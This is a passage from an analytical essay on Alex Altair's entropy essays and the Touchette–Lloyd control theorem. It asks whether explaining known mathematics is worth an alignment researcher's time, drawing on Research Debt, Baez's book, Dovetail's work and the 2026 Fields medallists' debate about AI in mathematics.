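The simplest example in Touchette and Lloyd has a system with two states, 0 and 1, and a controller that can only leave the state alone or flip it. If the states are equally likely, the entropy is one bit. A blind controller can't lower it, because neither action merges the states. A sighted controller can leave 0 alone and flip 1, so that the system always ends in 0. It has used one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy. If its sensor sometimes reports the wrong state, both numbers change together:

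| Sensor error rate | Mutual information | Final entropy | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 25% | 0.19 bits | 0.81 bits | 0.19 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

In the last row, the sensor is always wrong, so the controller flips every 0 and leaves every 1. The system always ends in 1, and its entropy falls by one bit. If the goal was 0, the controller fails every time. Entropy measures how narrow the range of outcomes is, but judging whether those outcomes are good requires an ordering of the states.

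A controller can also waste information. Suppose the state is already 0 nine times out of ten and the sensor has a 10% error rate. A controller that always acts on the sensor's reading has 0.21 bits of information about the state, but the final state is still 0 as often as before, so the entropy doesn't fall. If the controller had a third action, "set the state to 0", it could remove all the entropy without using the sensor, because that action merges the states.

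The proof groups the possible cases by the controller's action. Within each group the action is fixed, so the controller does no better than a blind one. Knowing the group reduces uncertainty about the starting state, on average, by the mutual information. The average final entropy within the groups is therefore at least the starting entropy, minus the mutual information, minus the largest drop a blind controller can achieve. Combining the groups can't bring the entropy below this average, so the same limit holds for the whole system.

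"Largest blind fall" means the largest over every possible starting distribution, a detail that *Proof Explained* says took a long time to appreciate. The paper describes a game in which a controller must match a string of five bits. A correct match produces 00000, and a wrong one produces any of the other 31 strings at random. Suppose the starting string is one of two, each equally likely. A sighted controller can remove the one bit of entropy with one bit of information. A blind one has to guess, and its best guess raises the entropy by about 2.5 bits. If the theorem used the blind result for this starting distribution, the sighted controller's fall could be at most −2.5 + 1 = −1.5 bits, which is false. The correct blind term is 0, because a blind controller can keep the entropy at zero when the starting string is certain.

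Altair and Harwood mainly want to use the theorem backwards. If a system's entropy falls further than any blind controller could reduce it, then its controller must have information about the system. This is a small step towards showing that successful agents must contain a model of the world, though having information about a state is much less than understanding how the world works.

The inference can be weak. In a gentler version of the game, where a wrong match leaves the string unchanged, a blind controller can lower the entropy by at most one bit. A controller that sees four of the five bits lowers it from 5 bits to 2.83. An observer can deduce from this 2.17-bit drop only that the controller has at least 1.17 bits of information, when it has four. The observer learns more by testing the same controller on strings that all end in 1. The controller then removes all four bits of entropy,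 which proves that it has at least three bits of information. In the harsher game, the same test proves that it has all four.

The theorem extends to continuous states, where differential entropy is useful. Touchette and Lloyd consider a controller that measures an object's position to the nearest cell of a grid and moves the centre of that cell to zero. Suppose the object could be anywhere along 4 metres and the cells are half a metre wide. There are eight cells, so the measurement provides 3 bits. After the move, the object lies somewhere in a half-metre interval around zero, and its differential entropy has fallen by 3 bits, from 2 to −1. Using centimetres would add 6.64 bits to both entropies, so the fall would be the same.

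In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow. If the range of possible positions doubles at every step, a controller has to gather at least one bit per step to stop the range from widening. *On the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) derives a lower limit on the rate at which information must flow to a controller that holds a noisy system in a target steady state, and applies it to both biology and engineering.

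All these results concern Shannon entropy, whereas Altair began with the entropy of a single state. One of the open problems in *Proof Explained* is a version of the theorem for Kolmogorov complexity, which would apply to individual states.

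## Whether explaining known mathematics is worth a researcher's time

Altair has never argued at length that explaining entropy was a better use of his time than trying to prove something new. Still, his writings suggest an argument with four premises:

- Research on optimization needs the concept of entropy.
- Existing texts fail the people who do that research.
- Someone who isn't an expert can serve them better.
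- The time would not have produced more as original research.

Altair says that he needed entropy and that the existing texts were poor. He doesn't say that a non-expert can do better, but he presumably thought he could, since he wrote the essays while disclaiming expertise. The comparison with original research is a reconstruction, because the essays don't discuss what else he might have done.

### Does research on optimization need entropy?

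Altair's measure of optimization requires only an ordering, a probability and a logarithm, so someone could fill in the table for three coin tosses without having heard of entropy. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* takes a different approach. In an exchange with Altair, the alignment researcher Abram Demski describes Flint's idea as spotting attractor basins, which are regions of starting states that all lead to the same outcome.

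Entropy is harder to avoid when researchers want to prove limits on what a system can do. Stating the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, which concerns what a controller gains by observing, requires entropy. But the theorem uses Shannon entropy, which any information theory textbook covers, and gives no special support to Altair's entropy of a single state.

A researcher's need for a concept also justifies only learning it, not explaining it to others. Altair says he "didn't intend to write a post" when he began.

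### A short book by an expert

*What Is Entropy?* (2024), by the mathematical physicist John Baez, is a good test of Altair's complaint about the existing texts. The book grew out of a course Baez taught in tweets.

| | Altair's essays | Baez's book |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The bits that distinguish one state from the others | The information we don't know about a situation but could learn |
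| Main examples | *Guess Who?* and the Rubik's Cube | Hydrogen gas |
| Reader | Knows logarithms and can skip the equations | Can follow a lot of mathematics but needs little physics |
| Second law | Promised for a later post | Mostly left out on purpose |
| State of the work | Three essays, with several promised posts missing | Finished |

Baez organises the book around the question of why hydrogen at room temperature and pressure has an entropy of about 23 bits per molecule, which is equivalent to about eight million equally likely possibilities. Chemists get the same figure from measurements of heat. Their tables list about 131 joules per kelvin per mole, and dividing this by the gas constant (8.314) and by the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693) gives 22.7 bits per molecule. None of Altair's essays connects bits to a measured property of a real substance, which he would need to do to support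 his claim that everything called entropy derives from his definition.

Baez leaves out the second law because he thinks a good explanation "would require another book", so it isn't surprising that Altair's promised post on the subject is missing.

Baez's book came out 21 months after Altair's introduction, so it isn't evidence against what Altair said about the texts available in 2022, but it does weaken the case for continuing. Baez's "unknown information" is what Shannon entropy measures, so his book prepares readers more directly for the Touchette–Lloyd theorem. Altair's introduction is still better for readers who want to skip the equations or think about entropy without any physics.

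### How readers responded

By June 2026, *Introduction to abstract entropy* had 252 points and 78 comments. It had the most points of any post on LessWrong's entropy page, followed by Soares's post on Kolmogorov complexity with 153. *Dealing with infinite entropy* had 76 points and nine comments, and the primer had 45 points and three comments. The later posts may have scored lower because fewer people opened them or because fewer people liked them. Points aren't enough to tell which, since they record only approval and some members' votes count for more than others'. There seem to be no tests of whether readers could use the concept afterwards.

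Points are an even worse guide to research value, because introductions to famous ideas tend to get more of them. The post on the Touchette–Lloyd theorem is much closer to alignment than the entropy post, but it had 31 points and no comments.

Links from other posts are slightly better evidence. Fourteen posts link to *Introduction to abstract entropy*. Three are Altair's own, and two others are counted twice because they appear on two forums, which leaves nine. These include a weekly digest, a list of next steps for people who had finished an AI safety course, and notices for two discussion meetings. Only Ebtekar's post on thermodynamic entropy announces new research on the subject, and Ebtekar and Hutter built on Gács's definition, not Altair's. But a researcher who learned entropy from Altair might then cite a textbook, and the list of links would not show that.

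Altair reviewed the essay himself for LessWrong's 2022 Review, because it needed a review to reach the next stage of the vote and nobody else had written one. He called it "timeless" and a central example of what people want on LessWrong "that isn't stuff about AI". This is an odd recommendation for something that began as alignment research, but it fits the evidence, since the essay clearly pleased a general audience and its effect on alignment research is hard to find.

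### The argument from research debt

The best-known argument for this kind of work, Olah and Carter's *Research Debt* (2017), is older than Altair's essays. Programmers speak of "technical debt" when they write code quickly and leave problems for later. Olah and Carter argue that researchers do something similar when they publish an idea in rough form and move on, because everyone who comes afterwards has to digest it again.

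Olah and Carter point out that an author explains an idea once, while every reader has to work to understand it. Suppose a rushed explanation takes ten hours to write and two hours to understand, and a careful one takes twenty hours to write and half an hour to understand. In a group of five people who each explain one idea to the others, each person spends 18 hours if everyone rushes and 22 if everyone takes care. In a group of fifty, each person spends 108 hours if everyone rushes and 44.5 if everyone takes care.

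Agent foundations is a small field, so this argument would be weak for an essay that only its researchers could use, but entropy has a far larger audience. LessWrong estimates that Altair's introduction takes 18 minutes to read and the essay on infinite entropy takes 11, so if enough people read them, saving each reader even a modest amount of time could make up for the months spent writing them.

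The argument also fits entropy imperfectly because Olah and Carter worry most about young ideas that nobody has digested, while physicists have been writing textbooks on entropy for more than a century. Altair complains that people in each field have digested only their own version. That gap is narrower, and filling it requires someone who understands several fields.

Here *Research Debt* counts against him. Olah and Carter say that researchers can't leave distillation, their word for this work, to "less skilled non-experts", because refining an idea can take as much understanding as discovering it. They also say that explainers have no career path, and they hoped their journal, *Distill*, would help create one. ML Anthology's *Distill 2017* page links to the journal's papers for each year from 2016 to 2021, but none later. The journal has ended, but the Alignment Forum's *Distillation &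 Pedagogy* page still quotes the essay.

### Mistakes, and what writing reveals

Altair's essays contain the kind of mistakes Olah and Carter might have predicted. A reader noticed that one interval was twice as wide as it should have been. The shortcut for comparing infinite entropies is a more serious mistake because it can give a wrong answer.

One reply is that writing exposes such gaps. For example, the argument with Scherlis made Altair spell out that his labels come before any probabilities. But the published essay contains the faulty shortcut and leaves out its derivation.

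Altair's account of learning helps explain why that omission matters. In *A simple model of math skill*, he writes that he often reaches the statement of a theorem and only then notices that he hasn't understood the definitions before it. Working through the proof helps him understand them better, because it shows why someone chose them and when the theorem fails. He distinguishes between checking that each step of a proof is valid, seeing intuitively why the result is true, and understanding why the steps express that intuition. He guesses that most mathematics students get through most of their classes without the third. A good explainer can provide this understanding, and a recent learner may remember better than an expert where the difficulty was. But an author who skips the steps can't be sure that they match the intuition.

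### What else he could have done

*A simple model of math skill* is also relevant to whether the project is worth a researcher's time. Altair thinks people learn to understand definitions first, then theorems, then proofs, but learn to create them in the opposite order. A student first proves theorems someone else has stated, later finds theorems worth proving, and finally comes up with useful definitions. In an established field, a newcomer can begin with open problems. Agent foundations has no agreed definitions, so its researchers must begin with the hardest skill. Altair says he "certainly cannot reliably do it yet", and he implies that he doesn't consider himself to have any results.

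If so, the entropy essays probably displaced little original research, and studying a successful definition closely was reasonable training. The defence is awkward, though, because it works only while the researcher isn't producing results.

Altair's historical examples support both sides. Mathematicians had the main theorems of calculus in the late 1600s but no fully rigorous definition of a limit until the 1800s. They proved the law of large numbers in 1713, and Kolmogorov gave probability its accepted axioms in 1933. Cleaning up a definition can therefore be a major achievement, but researchers can also make a lot of progress without it.

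In comments on LessWrong, Altair argues that a field acquires shared methods when someone solves a problem that everyone already agrees is important, because even people who disagree about theory can see that the solution works. He says the problem can be "everyone is confused", and suggests that the Church–Turing thesis solved such a problem, but he thinks these cases are uncommon. By this standard, a clear account of entropy prepares for the work that would establish agent foundations as a field, unless it also clears up a confusion about agents.

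Altair himself acknowledges a different drawback in *Subscribe to my Inkhaven feed* (2025), which announces that he will spend November at a retreat where everyone publishes a blog post each day. He usually tries to lay out his whole understanding of a subject, which he calls "effectively equivalent to writing a book", and "almost all of the time", he says, he gives up and never publishes what he has written. His blog had 15 posts in 11 years. He illustrates everything he wanted to say about entropy with a dense mathematical diagram full of crossing lines. He would like to write a book one day, but thinks he should first get better at publishing.

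Altair has also seen people publish often, say one thing at a time and leave loose ends. He believes that many of them write more than he does, and even write better. This is a strong objection to the entropy sequence as he planned it. Each of the three essays can be read on its own, so readers lost little when he stopped, but they never got the promised explanation of how the named types of entropy fit together, which was what existing texts lacked most.

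### Explanations that led to theorems

Altair's group, Dovetail, has continued to explain other people's mathematics, usually results much closer to agents. The *Our Writings* page on its website lists two explanations of the Internal Model Principle, a result from control theory. The principle is usually stated as the claim that a feedback regulator must contain a model of its environment. For example, a device that cancels a steady hum completely must contain something that can oscillate at the same frequency. One explanation calls the usual statement "one of those sentences where every word needs a footnote". The other builds a simplified version of the principle so that readers can see what its assumptions do.

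The best evidence that exposition can lead to research is on the same page, which lists an explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem. The theorem comes from a 1970 paper in which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. People still dispute whether the paper shows this. Dovetail also proved a new version, for a regulator that has imperfect knowledge of its surroundings and tries to minimise the entropy of an output. Explaining a disputed theorem carefully is a natural way to work out how to state a better one. This research on agents also needed entropy, though again in Shannon's sense.

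Dovetail's wiki avoids the problem of the unfinished sequence, because a missing page leaves a gap without breaking an argument that later pages depend on. Altair explains that agent foundations draws on too many fields for a single linear outline, so he wrote linked pages that let readers choose how much background they want. He intends the wiki to remain a work in progress. But he writes it for people who already know the field of AI risk, a much smaller audience than the one for entropy.

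*The Iliad Intensive course materials* (2026), a larger project than Altair's, come from a month-long, full-time course on alignment for people with strong backgrounds in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. About 20 people contributed, and *What is the Iliad Intensive?* (2026) says that the authors have expertise in the subjects they cover. The materials include exercises with solutions, so students can check their understanding. The module on agent foundations covers the "thermodynamics of optimization", but the course lists information theory as something to know beforehand. The organisers evidently expect mathematically trained students to manage with existing texts on entropy, which suggests that Altair's complaint applies mainly to readers with less training.

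The organisers also collected feedback from the students who took the course in April 2026. Most liked it, but some found the teaching uneven or doubted the choice of topics. There were also disputes about the content, despite the expertise behind it. According to the course summary, an agent that reliably avoids self-defeating choices must behave as if it had consistent preferences. A reader who had published an argument against this claim was surprised to find no reference to it. The release had 162 points on the LessWrong profile of Gietelink Oldenziel, who co-wrote the announcement. Altair's introduction had more, although the course offers far more material and a better way to check what people learn.

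### When AI can prove the theorems

In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating it as a race. They write that mathematicians normally spend years discussing and simplifying a proof until a student can learn it from a textbook, and that without people to do this, ideas from AI "would never become fully alive".

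If they are right, exposition is part of the main work of mathematics. William Thurston, another Fields medallist, said much the same in 1994 when he wrote that mathematicians produce "human understanding" (quoted in Collas 2026). AI also affects Altair's choice, because a researcher who spends a month explaining a theorem gives up less when a machine can prove theorems quickly.

Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, doesn't share the other medallists' view of the goal and declined to sign their letter. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum, with people who seek understanding in order to solve problems at one end and people who solve problems in order to understand at the other. He thinks mathematics has benefited from both. Altair is nearer the first group, since he says he studied entropy to get a tool for research on optimization.

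In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, and he calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Altair partly agrees, having written that engineers learn theorems while mathematicians learn proofs. But a theorem is useful in this way only after someone has chosen the right definitions, which agent foundations hasn't yet done. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan asks why anyone should expect AI to become excellent at proving theorems and stay weak at everything else.

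Explanation is one of those other things. In January 2026, after an AI system solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, Tao was less interested in the solution than in AI's new ability to "rapidly write and rewrite expositions" (quoted in *AI Solves Erdős Problem #728*, 2026). A beginner who gets stuck on the Rubik's Cube example can now ask AI to explain the same idea with playing cards, so a carefully written essay saves each reader less than Olah and Carter expected. Some mathematicians will refuse the help. Peter Scholze, one of the 25 signatories, says in a statement on the University of Edinburgh's website that he generally avoids reading text by AI.

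AI explanations are less of a substitute for what a writer learns by writing one. Gowers recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He took the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those, which are 12, 18, 24 and so on, going up by 6 each time. He didn't prove the theorem, but when his teachers later covered differences, he understood them much better than he would have otherwise. Similarly, Altair may have learned more from writing the entropy essays than anyone did from reading them. He could have learned much of this without publishing them, but then Scherlis and the other commenters could not have corrected him.
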